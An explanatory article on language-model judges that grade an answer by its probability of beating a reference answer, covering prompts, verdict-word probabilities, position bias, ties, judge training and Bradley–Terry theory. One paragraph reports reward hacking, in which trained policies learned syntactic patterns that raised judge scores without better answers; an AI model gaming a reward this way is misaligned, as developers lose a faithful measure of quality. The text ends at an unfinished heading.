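# Language-model judges that score an answer by its probability of beating a reference answer

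## Judging an answer by comparing it with a reference

Developers of language models often use one language model, the *judge*, to grade the answers of another. They use the grades to compare models or as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. In the method described here, the judge receives a question, a *candidate answer* to grade and a *reference answer* chosen beforehand. The grade is the *win probability*, which is the judge's probability that the candidate is better than the reference. The reference may be a known correct solution, an expert's answer or another model's answer.

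### Three questions about one answer

Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The reference answer pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives fifty pairs that each sum to 101, for a total of 5,050. The candidate answer also reaches 5,050, but by putting n = 100 into the formula n(n + 1)/2. We can ask a judge three quite different questions about this candidate.

A judge can grade a candidate answer in three ways. In *absolute scoring*, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 and doesn't need to see the reference. In a *correctness check*, it gives 1 if the answer agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't. In *reference comparison*, it judges whether the answer is better than the reference, and the grade is the win probability. If the reference is perfect and the candidate equals it, an ideal judge gives 10, 1 and 0.5. The 0.5 looks like half marks, although nothing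 is wrong with the answer.

The grades differ in other ways when one of the two answers is wrong, say 5,000 instead of 5,050. An ideal judge would then grade as follows.

| Case | Absolute score | Correctness check | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right and equally good | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Candidate wrong, reference right | low | 0 | near 0 |
| Candidate right, reference wrong | 10 | 0 | near 1 |

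The bottom row matters because references are sometimes wrong. A correctness check takes the reference as the truth, so a mistake in the reference can make it mark a correct answer wrong. A judge that compares the two answers can, at least in principle, notice the mistake. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes how ByteDance's Seed team checked references when preparing training data for its reasoning model. The team treated a reference as suspect if strong models repeatedly agreed on a different answer, and human experts then reviewed those questions.

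A win probability of 0.5 means that the answer ties with the reference, not that it is half correct. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) interpret the scale this way in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where 0.5 means the candidate is on a par with the reference and a higher score means the judge considers it better. How good a tie is depends on the reference, so tying with an expert's proof is a much better result than tying with a careless chatbot reply. A judge that cannot tell two answers apart will also give 0.5, so a single grade does not show whether the answers are equally good or the judge could not distinguish them.

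The correctness check and the reference comparison are easy to confuse because the judge receives the same three texts in both: question, reference and candidate. The terms in use do not help much to tell them apart. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, use "reference-based" for the correctness check, where the reward depends on whether the candidate agrees with a *ground-truth answer*, a reference taken to be correct. *RRC* (2026), on the other hand, discusses rewards built from "anchor responses", which are answers that serve as points of comparison. The surest guide is the instruction given to the judge. The prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clearly sets up a comparison. It labels the model's answer A and a high-quality reference B, tells the judge that A may be better if it follows the user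 more closely, is safer or fits the requested style, and requires a verdict of A or B. *Seed1.5-Thinking* uses both kinds of judge in one training run. One returns YES if the candidate is mathematically equivalent to the reference. The other judges which of two answers is superior, and its probability of YES or NO is the reward.

### Tasks with a good answer and no test

For the sum of 1 to 100 the comparison adds little, since a few lines of code can test whether the final number is 5,050. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) writes this kind of reward as

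$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*],$$

where y is the candidate, y* the reference, and the right-hand side equals 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Unit tests for computer code do the same work. Where such a test exists, there is no strong reason to ask a judge which answer it likes better.

However, such tests don't work for all questions with definite answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) divides verifiable tasks into easy ones, which simple rules can grade, and hard ones, where it takes reasoning to see that two answers are equivalent. Yan and colleagues tested the widely used rule-based program math-verify on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. It judged 85.6% of numerical answers correctly but only 51.6% of free-text answers, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job, got 94.8% and 90.8% right, respectively.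 So a correctness check may itself need a language model as judge, even though it only determines whether the two answers agree.

For a great many requests agreement is the wrong thing to look for. A reply can meet some of a user's instructions and miss others, and *Soft-SVeRL* calls a plain right-or-wrong reward too coarse for such cases. Creative writing, translation and role-play go further still, because two excellent replies may have hardly a sentence in common. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, ran into an extreme case when they trained a companion model for empathetic conversation. A reply that feels natural to an expressive user may strike a guarded one as intrusive, and they saw no universal standard that could settle the matter. What they could get was a decent example. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write reference replies, and gave their own model a reward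 of +1 only when its reply surpassed the reference. (They used the comparison as a yes-or-no verdict here and did not pass on a probability.)

The main attraction of this method is that it needs a good example rather than a rule for scoring answers. Writing a rule that separates good condolence letters from bad ones is nearly impossible, but finding one good letter is easy. A candidate letter can take a different approach from the reference and still win. The drawback is that nothing outside the judge confirms the verdict, as unit tests do for code, so the reward is only as good as the judge's taste.

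### What happens to the grade in training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the *policy*, and each answer it produces during training is a *rollout*. The training program draws a question from a collection, the policy writes one or more rollouts, a *reward model* gives each rollout a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with high rewards more probable. This cycle often repeats for thousands of batches. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a whole answer usually counts as a single move and gets a single reward, whereas in the textbook setting an agent makes many moves and collects rewards along the way.

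A reward of, say, 0.6 is hard to use without an expected reward to compare it with, and the standard algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward. The reward minus the prediction is the *advantage*, and the optimizer makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. PPO also limits the size of each step. With a 20% limit, it stops raising the probability of a word from a rollout with a positive advantage once that probability reaches 1.2 times its old value.

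Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does not need the additional network. The policy writes several rollouts for the same question, and GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expectation. If four rollouts have win probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the advantages are −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1. (The usual version then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) Training makes the 0.3 rollout more likely, even though the judge rates it as probably worse than the reference. A policy can therefore learn from a reference that it never beats, provided that the rewards within a group differ. If they were all equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

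Any such procedure raises the reward, but that does not necessarily make the answers better. Shen and colleagues define *reward hacking* as exploiting flaws in the reward function to maximize reward without achieving what the designers intended. In their own training runs at ByteDance, the policy learned syntactic patterns that raised its scores without improving its answers. This requires no intention to cheat. If the judge overrates some feature, rollouts with that feature receive more reward, and the optimizer makes them more common. Lambert describes a common precaution, subtracting a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which slows the drift but leaves the judge's errors in place.

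### Scores, differences and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models come in two main designs. A *scalar reward model* takes a question and one answer and outputs a single unbounded number. It is usually a trained language model with a small added layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. A *generative reward model* is a judge in the sense used so far. It gives its verdict as text or as the probability of a verdict word, often after writing out some reasoning.

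A scalar reward model has to learn its scores from somewhere, and people are poor at assigning numbers to answers. They are better at choosing the better of two. The Bradley–Terry model connects such choices with scores. It assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. An answer of strength 3 thus beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score s, the chance that a candidate y beats a reference r becomes

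$$P(y \text{ beats } r) = \sigma\big(s(y) - s(r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, the tie from the table above. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88, while a deficit of 2 gives about 0.12. Each further point of lead adds less, because the curve flattens as it nears 1.

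For each pair of answers that a person has compared, training adjusts the model's scores to make the person's choice more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. It is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no predictions. A score of 3.2 therefore has no fixed meaning on its own. Subtracting a reference answer's score and applying the sigmoid turns it into the probability that the answer beats the reference, which does have a fixed meaning. A judge that reads both answers side by side produces a probability without scoring either one, and its verdicts need not fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

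A bounded reward also helps when one training run mixes tasks with and without correctness checks. A check gives a reward of 0 or 1, which an unbounded score on the other tasks can outweigh. *Seed1.5-Thinking* reports steadier mixed training with a pairwise judge than with a conventional reward model. Its tentative explanation, which is plausible, is that the judge doesn't produce outlier scores.

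### From paired comparisons to training runs

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items that people compare two at a time. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it much later. In Lambert's history, the main starting point is a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. People chose between short clips of agents playing Atari games, a reward model was trained on their choices, and the agents were then trained on the reward model's output. Researchers began applying this method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT.

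In 2023 the chat evaluation MT-Bench helped popularize a method that avoided the expense of training a reward model. Researchers gave a general-purpose language model written instructions, a question and two answers, and asked it to reply A, B or C, with C for a tie. Developers soon used such judges to produce training data as well as to rank chatbots.

Accounts of large training runs from 2025 onward describe judges that compare an answer with a reference. Shen and colleagues trained a judge on pairs of answers that people had compared. On reasoning tasks, the judge compared rollouts with a ground-truth answer. On other tasks, a Bradley–Terry reward model chose the best of several sampled answers as the reference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 196 billion parameters, describes a similar split. Programs and model-based checkers grade the tasks that have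 a test. For the other tasks, a judge that reasons before it answers compares each response with a fixed reference and outputs a confidence score. The training system converts that score into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses it as the reward.

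## Getting a probability out of the judge

A language model produces text, but a reward has to be a number, so developers write a prompt containing the two answers, obtain a verdict, convert it to a number and correct that number for the order in which the answers appeared. Published judges differ most in how the verdict is converted. Some developers use the probability of a single word, some count wins over repeated judgements, and some train the judge to output a confidence score.

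### The prompt and the label on the reference

The prompt contains the question, both answers and an instruction on what counts as better. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) use a very short prompt in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. They ask in one sentence whether one response is better than the other, and request yes or no. Their template has room for a special rule, which they normally leave empty. The creative-writing judge in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), developed at Alibaba, receives general writing principles, adds principles suited to the request, criticizes both answers and then gives each a score from 0 to 10. The answer with the higher score wins.

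Even with a one-sentence prompt, the developer has to keep track of which answer YES stands for. Xu and colleagues describe asking the judge whether the candidate beats the reference, but in the template printed in their paper, YES means that the reference beats the candidate. If the developer mixes up the two, a win probability of 0.8 becomes 0.2, and the policy learns to write worse answers.

Another choice is whether to tell the judge which answer is the reference. Xu and colleagues' question doesn't indicate which one it is. The prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* labels the reference as high-quality, introduces the candidate as an answer "that may need improvement" and always puts the candidate first. The judge reasons step by step, writes a critique of the candidate and then names the winner. The judge must know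 which answer to criticize because the critique goes to a model that tries to improve the candidate and never receives the reference.

Labelling the reference makes most sense when it is a ground-truth answer and the judge could not have solved the problem itself. A wrong derivation can then look as convincing as a right one, and the label gives the judge information it lacks. The case for labelling is weaker when the reference is only presumed to be good, as in the experiments with this prompt, where GPT-4o wrote the references and nobody had established that each one was good. The prompt includes a reminder that the candidate may still win, but this doesn't show how much the label affects the judgment.

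Suppose the label lowers the candidate's score by 1 before the sigmoid is applied. If the candidate and the reference are identical, the win probability is then σ(−1), or about 0.27, instead of 0.5. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct this, because the label moves with the reference. This does limited harm in GRPO, because the penalty is the same for every rollout for a question and better rollouts still score higher. But a large penalty can push all the win probabilities close to 0, where they hardly differ, and a judge that only names a winner may choose the reference over every rollout.

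In evaluation, nothing protects against the bias introduced by labeling one answer as the reference, so it directly affects the reported figure. Hiding the label is therefore the safer default when 0.5 is supposed to mean a tie. A developer who prefers to keep the label can measure its effect by giving the judge two copies of the same answer and labeling one as the reference.

### The probability of a verdict word

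A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then choosing one. (Strictly speaking it works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) A developer can end the prompt at the point where the verdict belongs and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without letting the model write anything. If "yes" means that the candidate is better, the win probability is

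$$w = \sigma\big(\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})\big) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

The difference of the two logarithms is the *margin*. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other openings such as "Both", the margin is log 3, about 1.10, and the win probability is 0.75. The win probability depends only on how the model divides its probability between the two permitted verdicts. Without this step, the reward would be 0.60, and it would fall whenever the model became more likely to begin its reply with another word.

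The judge that *Seed1.5-Thinking* uses for tasks without a test gets its reward from the verdict word. The Seed team took the design from Xu and colleagues and trained the judge on human preferences between answers, mainly in creative writing and summarization. The team says that the design avoids outlier scores and that comparing the answers directly keeps the judge from dwelling on irrelevant details. Subtracting two separately computed scalar rewards and applying the sigmoid would also avoid outliers, because it would keep every reward between 0 and 1.

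*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared extracting a probability from the judge with letting it write its verdict, using four sizes of the open model Qwen3. The judges decided whether a single answer met a stated criterion, not whether it beat a reference answer, but the probability was extracted in the same way. The paper also tested a *probe*, a small linear classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal state. On a general benchmark in the paper, the three approaches reached the following weighted accuracy before any fine-tuning of the model.

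| Model size (parameters) | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.802 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.518 | 0.766 | 0.875 |
| 4 billion | 0.790 | 0.893 | 0.913 |
| 8 billion | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.914 |

The probability beat the written verdict at every size, by a wide margin in the small models and a narrow one in the largest. Part of the advantage arose because small models often wrote something that a program could not read as a verdict, and Xie and colleagues counted such outputs as invalid. The probe's lead means that a small model's internal state contains information about the answer that doesn't reach its choice between "yes" and "no". The gap was larger on science questions, where the model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.449 with yes/no probabilities and 0.835 with a probe, on a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight. GPT-4o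 supplied both the correct labels in these tests and the labels for training the probes, so the probes had been trained to reproduce the judgments of the model whose labels were used to score them.

### When the judge reasons first

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the probability of the verdict word is conditional on that reasoning. Suppose the judge has written that the candidate covers the question more fully and contains no errors. A verdict for the reference would contradict that text, so nearly all the probability goes to the candidate. The candidate's probability might be 0.99 even if the judge would favor the reference in three out of ten fresh runs.

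In symbols, let z be one possible line of reasoning. The judge's overall win probability is an average over all of them:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{yes} \mid z).$$

If 70% of the judge's lines of reasoning end with a probability of 0.99 and 30% end with 0.01, the average is 0.696. Any single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01, which looks very confident but shows only which answer the judge favored in that run.

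Agreement among a judge's repeated verdicts is poor evidence that they are right. When Jia and colleagues trained such a judge, they sampled several judgements of each training pair and discarded the pairs on which the judgements were all right or all wrong, because such pairs provide nothing to learn from. Late in training they were discarding more than 95% of the pairs, which means the judge reached the same verdict on a given pair almost every time. Yet on unseen creative writing it agreed with people in only 57.5% of cases, though its verdicts may have been less uniform there than on the training pairs.

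Reasoning can still make a judge more accurate. The Seed team built two judges to check correctness, one that answers YES or NO at once and one that reasons first. When equivalent answers had different forms, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288, the quick judge sometimes returned YES and sometimes NO. On 456 answers labelled by hand, it was right 82.7% of the time and the reasoning judge 99.3%. The team had picked those answers because the quick judge was inconsistent on them, so the gap on ordinary answers is surely smaller. On the training examples, both judges were right more than 98% of the time. Reasoning may also help less with a poem, where no calculation can settle the verdict.

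### Counting wins over repeated judgements

To avoid depending on one line of reasoning, the developer can run the judge k times with some randomness in its word choice and use the share of wins as the win probability. Six wins in eight runs give 0.75. Xu and colleagues mention this kind of voting as a way to average out the variability that written reasoning introduces. It also works for judges that produce two scores instead of a verdict word, such as the one used by Jia and colleagues, because each pair of scores has a winner.

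The estimate is rough unless k, the number of runs, is large. If the judge would favour the candidate in 70% of all possible runs, the share of wins has a standard deviation of 0.46 with one run, 0.16 with eight and 0.08 with 32. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many runs. Eight runs also allow only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8, so two rollouts of slightly different quality will often receive the same reward.

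Taking the majority of eight judgements raised the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' judge from 57.5% to 59.2% on literary and workplace writing, and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday messages and posts. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of similar size in mathematics. The reasoning model QwQ-32B chose among 64 solutions to each competition problem in a knockout tournament, comparing two solutions at a time. One tournament per problem (63 comparisons) gave 72.1% correct answers, and a majority vote over eight tournaments (504 comparisons) gave 73.4%. These figures measure only the accuracy of the majority verdict. Calibration tests are needed to show whether an answer that wins 6 out of 8 judgements really has a 75% chance of being better.

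In reinforcement learning, repeated judging quickly adds up to a lot of computation. For tasks that depend on human preferences, *Step 3.5 Flash* draws 512 questions at a time and samples 8 rollouts for each, or 4,096 candidates. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference takes 4,096 comparisons, whereas comparing the 8 rollouts with one another would take 28 per question, or 14,336 in all. But judging each candidate against the reference eight times in each order would take 65,536 judgements. At 500 words of reasoning per judgement, the judge would write about 33 million words for a single batch. A judge that gives its verdict immediately writes one word per judgement, or none if the program only reads the probabilities.

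Repeated judgements are arguably unnecessary in training. If a single judgement gives a reward of 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, the reward still averages 0.7, and much of the noise cancels over thousands of rollouts. When Jia and colleagues used two judgements per rollout instead of one, the trained model's scores rose only slightly, from 8.29 to 8.35 on a public writing benchmark and from 3.84 to 3.86 on their own test. That gain is too small to justify doubling the judge's work. Repeated judgements are much easier to justify when the aim is to grade one answer fairly, because the noise isn't averaged out later.

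### A trained confidence score

The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* also reasons first, but it then gives a confidence score, which becomes the win rate, instead of only a verdict. A score can indicate a narrow win, whereas the probability of a verdict word rarely does once the reasoning has favored one answer. The score still depends on a single line of reasoning, so another run might produce a different one.

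Developers can also adjust the score to correct for things they don't want to reward. Judges tend to favor longer answers, and a policy trained on their verdicts tends to become wordy. *Step 3.5 Flash* lowers the confidence score of long answers before converting it to a win rate. Suppose the conversion is the sigmoid, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies, and a long answer loses 0.5 points. The win rate then drops from 0.50 to 0.38 for an answer level with the reference, but only from 0.88 to 0.82 for an answer with a score of 2. The penalty is therefore largest when the two answers are close, which is when extra length is most likely to have changed the verdict. The reward also can't fall below 0, as it could if the penalty were subtracted from the win rate.

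A response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receives a reward of zero, however well it compares with the reference. This is sensible because a made-up citation may make an answer look better than an honest one.

### Correcting for order

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which is known as position bias. Jia and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of pairs in which the better answer came first exactly half the time. It gave the first answer the higher score in about 60% of cases. They then fine-tuned their own judge on Claude's judgements, keeping only pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. The new judge also had a marked bias, but towards the second answer. Position bias can therefore go in either direction, and balanced training data may not remove it.

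The usual correction is to ask twice, with the answers swapped. Suppose the question is whether the first answer is better than the second. Xu and colleagues then take the mean

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{candidate first}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{reference first})\big].$$

When the reference comes first, "no" is the verdict in the candidate's favour, so the score averages P(yes) from the prompt with the candidate first and P(no) from the prompt with the reference first. If the two answers are identical, the two prompts are too, so P(yes) and P(no) add up to 1. The score is then exactly 0.5, even for a judge that answers "yes" nine times in ten. Averaging therefore removes a general tendency to answer "yes" as well as the bias towards the answer shown first.

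One can average the probabilities from the two orders, as Xu and colleagues do, or average the margins and then apply the sigmoid. The results differ slightly. If the margin in the candidate's favour is 1.2 in one order and 0.2 in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.659, while averaging the margins first gives 0.668.

| | Candidate first | Candidate second | Average | Win probability |
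|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0.769 | 0.550 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| Averaging margins | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.668 |

The margins are consistent with the candidate being better by 0.7 and the first position being worth 0.5, which the candidate gains in one order and loses in the other. If position bias shifts the margin by a fixed amount, averaging the margins removes it completely and 0.668 is the correct probability. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a value slightly closer to 0.5.

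When the position bias is mild, averaging the margins gives nearly the same result as averaging the probabilities. If the bonus for being shown first is 4 instead of 0.5, the margins become 4.7 and −3.3. Their average is still 0.7, which still gives a probability of 0.668, but the separate probabilities are 0.991 and 0.036, which average to 0.513. Unless the bonus really is fixed, I would trust the lower figure more, because a judge's verdicts provide very little information about the answers if they reverse whenever the answers change places.

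Averaging the two orders brought a small gain in Xu and colleagues' tests. On their own data, the judge was right 68.3% of the time in one order and 68.4% in the other, and averaging raised this to 69.5%. On the public benchmark RewardBench, accuracy rose from 89.5% and 90.2% to 91.0%. On a third set, with unfamiliar questions, accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, and averaging only matched the better order. That is still useful, because nobody knows beforehand which order will be better.

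Asking the judge once in each order doubles the compute, unless the developer already samples several judgements and can use each order for half of them. In their final runs, Toshniwal and colleagues similarly repeated the selection 32 times with the solutions in random order and took the majority choice.

Training runs sometimes show the judge the two answers in the same order every time. Every rollout then has the same advantage or handicap, which largely cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The training method Writing-RL deliberately places the candidate second. A fixed order is harder to justify in evaluation, where the bias stays in the result.

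### Ties

Ties need a special rule only when the judge names a winner. If the judge instead reports the probability of "yes" or "no", evenly matched answers should come out near 0.5. The prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* allows only A or B, so the judge must choose arbitrarily between two equally good answers, and their position or length may decide the choice. If the prompt does allow a tie, the natural rule is to count it as half a win. Five wins, two ties and one loss in eight runs then give a win probability of 6/8, or 0.75.

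Jia and colleagues treat ties differently when training the judge and the policy. The judge earns +1 for a correct preference, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for equal scores. The policy earns +1 only if its rollout scores higher than the reference in every judgement, and −1 otherwise, so a tie or a split between two judgements is penalised as much as a clear defeat. This pushes the policy to win outright, but the average reward can no longer be read as a win probability. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a rollout with inconsistent judgements should get −1 or a neutral 0.

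### Training the judge

A general-purpose model can act as a judge with only a prompt, but the large training runs use judges trained on human preferences. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 261,760 pairs of answers that people had compared. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct word, "yes" or "no". Every pair appears in both orders within the same batch, and a second penalty, the squared difference between the win probabilities in the two orders, discourages position bias. For the probabilities 0.769 and 0.550, the second penalty is 0.048. Xu and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, which reduces it to 0.0048, compared with main penalties of 0.26 and 0.60. They kept it small to preserve some difference between the positions, and they still average the two orders when they use the judge.

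*Step 3.5 Flash* first fine-tuned a chat model on judging prompts, then applied reinforcement learning with a log-sigmoid loss, the same kind that trains scalar reward models. If s is the confidence score in favour of the answer that people preferred, the loss is −log σ(s). Suppose people prefer the candidate in 70% of a group of similar cases that all get the same score. The score in the candidate's favour that minimizes the average loss is then log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and its sigmoid is 0.7. The loss therefore pushes scores towards values whose sigmoids are the correct probabilities.

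Jia and colleagues give the judge a reward of +1 for a correct preference if the two scores are at least 2 points apart, proportionally less if they are closer, and −1 for a wrong preference whatever the gap. A smaller gap therefore lowers the reward for being right without reducing the penalty for being wrong, so whenever the judge is more likely right than wrong, its best choice is a gap of 2 or more. Scores of 8 and 6 may therefore reflect a probability only slightly above 50%, and the share of wins over repeated judgements is a better basis for a probability.

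The training also adjusted for position bias. If the judge preferred the first answer in 60% of a batch's comparisons, correct verdicts for the first answer counted 0.8 times as much as usual and correct verdicts for the second counted 1.2 times as much. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already brought the average preference close to 50%, and the weighting mainly reduced the swings from batch to batch.

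A reasoning judge with only two possible verdicts will often reach the correct one through bad reasoning, and rewarding every correct verdict reinforces that reasoning. *Step 3.5 Flash* therefore adds another model, MetaRM, which checks the reasoning and reduces the judge's training reward when a correct preference rests on flawed logic. In a comparison over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the judge with MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark than the judge without it.

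Training can also make a judge's written verdicts more accurate but its probabilities less accurate. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their models to write out yes-or-no verdicts. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised the accuracy of the written verdicts on the general benchmark from 0.518 to 0.902, but the accuracy of the yes/no probabilities fell from 0.766 to 0.713. Developers who want to use the probability should therefore test it separately after training, even if the written verdicts have improved.

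## How the method relates to Bradley–Terry preference models

A scalar reward model can produce a win probability by scoring the candidate and the reference separately. A judge that reads both answers together can also produce preferences that no set of separate scores can reproduce. Preference as Reward, a variant of the method, uses only separate scores, so its experiments on four base models don't test judges that read both answers together.

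### From two scores to a probability

The Bradley–Terry win probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the candidate's score and the reference's, σ(s(y) − s(r)). Suppose the reference scores 1 and two candidates score 3 and 5. The differences are 2 and 4, so the win probabilities are σ(2) = 0.881 and σ(4) = 0.982. Adding 10 to every score gives 11, 13 and 15, which leaves the differences and the probabilities unchanged. Without the reference, applying the sigmoid directly to the candidates' scores would give 0.953 and 0.993 before the shift and more than 0.99999 for both after it.

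The arbitrary constant can differ from one question to the next. People normally compare two answers to the same question, so adding an amount that depends only on the question doesn't change the reward model's predictions, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out. A score of 3 may therefore be excellent for one question and poor for another. Subtracting the reference's score from the candidate's removes the constant, because both scores contain it.

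None of this matters to a developer who only wants the best of several answers. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the answer with the highest score also has the highest win probability. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model used for this purpose only has to put the answers in the right order. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the rewards matter too, because the policy is trained to maximize the average reward.

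An example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), shows how the two averages can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Three answers have strengths of 1, 2 and 9, which means scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A steady policy always gives the middle answer. An erratic policy gives the weakest answer two times in three and the strongest one time in three. The erratic policy has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the steady policy wins 50 of every 99 contests between them. With the weakest answer as the reference, the average win probability is 0.67 for the steady policy and 0.63 for the erratic one. Raw scores thus give more credit for occasional brilliance than win probabilities do. (A policy with a free choice would always give the strongest answer. The conflict arises only when something restricts the choice, such as a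 penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

Large leads, which the sigmoid compresses, are also harder to estimate than small ones. Near a probability of 0.5, an error of 0.01 changes the score difference by 0.04. Near 0.982, the same error changes it by 0.45 or 0.82, depending on its direction. Sun and colleagues' error bound for trained reward models grows in the same way, and they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

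### Preferences that no set of scores reproduces

A judge that reads both answers can give any probability to any pair. Suppose it compares candidates A and B with references R1 and R2 and gives these win probabilities:

| | Against R1 | Against R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 |

No single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits this table. A does better than B against R1, which requires A to have the higher score, but B does better than A against R2, which requires the opposite. From the verdicts against R1, we would estimate A's score to be 0.44 points above B's and predict that A beats B 61% of the time in a direct contest. From the verdicts against R2, we would estimate A's score to be 1.02 points below B's and predict that A wins 26% of the time.

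A sensible judge could plausibly produce such numbers. For example, A might be accurate but dry, while B is lively but has a small error. R1 has a serious error, so accuracy decides the comparison and A is more likely than B to beat it. R2 is as accurate as A and slightly better written, so style decides and B is more likely than A to beat it.

The order B, R2, A, R1 agrees with every verdict in the table about which answer is better, so the preferences contain no cycle. Only the sizes of the probabilities conflict. The Bradley–Terry model implies *strong stochastic transitivity*: if one answer is more likely than not to beat a second, and the second is more likely than not to beat a third, then the first must beat the third with a probability at least as high as either of those. B beats R2, R2 beats A, and A beats R1 with probability 0.70. B should therefore beat R1 with probability at least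 0.70, but its probability is only 0.60.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) looked for such violations in the choices of language models. Its null hypothesis was that a model has one underlying ranking and that any inconsistency is noise around it. The paper found significant violations (p < 0.01) for every combination of model and dataset. The datasets included Moral Machine, a collection of ethical dilemmas. One of the null models fitted the curve relating score differences to probabilities instead of assuming a sigmoid, so a poorly fitting sigmoid doesn't explain the result. However, choosing between moral options is a different task from grading answers, and a significant violation can still be small. A judge therefore seems unlikely to fit Bradley–Terry exactly, but it is still unknown how large the error in its win probabilities would be.

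A group's preferences can also form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three answers in the orders Z, X, Y; Y, Z, X; and X, Y, Z. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A judge that correctly predicts the choice of a randomly selected person has to reproduce this cycle. A scalar reward model trained on each pair equally often would give the answers equal scores and predict three ties.

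A model can also represent a cycle without reading both answers together. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each answer a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. It combines two vectors so that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result. For example, the vectors could be arrows of length 1 in a plane, and the result could be the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. If three arrows are 120 degrees apart, each scores 0.87 against the next, which the sigmoid turns into a win probability of 0.70.

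### With one reference, the order is consistent

These contradictions don't arise in a training run with a single reference per question, because each candidate gets only one win probability and the candidates can always be ranked by it. Bradley–Terry scores of 0 for R1, 0.85 for A and 0.41 for B exactly reproduce the judge's verdicts against R1. Only a second reference, or a direct comparison of A with B, would show that the judge's verdicts don't fit the model.

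The order of the candidates still depends on which reference the developer chose. Training favors A over B when the reference is R1, and B over A when it is R2. In the three-person example, Z ranks first against reference X, X ranks first against Y, and Y ranks first against Z. Leaderboards that change with the baseline have the same problem. With scalar scores, a different reference changes the gaps between win probabilities but never the order of the candidates.

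Averaging over several references also produces a single ranking. When R1 and R2 are equally common, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.625, so B ranks first. But A would rank first if R1 made up more than five-sevenths of the comparisons.

### Scores depend on which answers people compared

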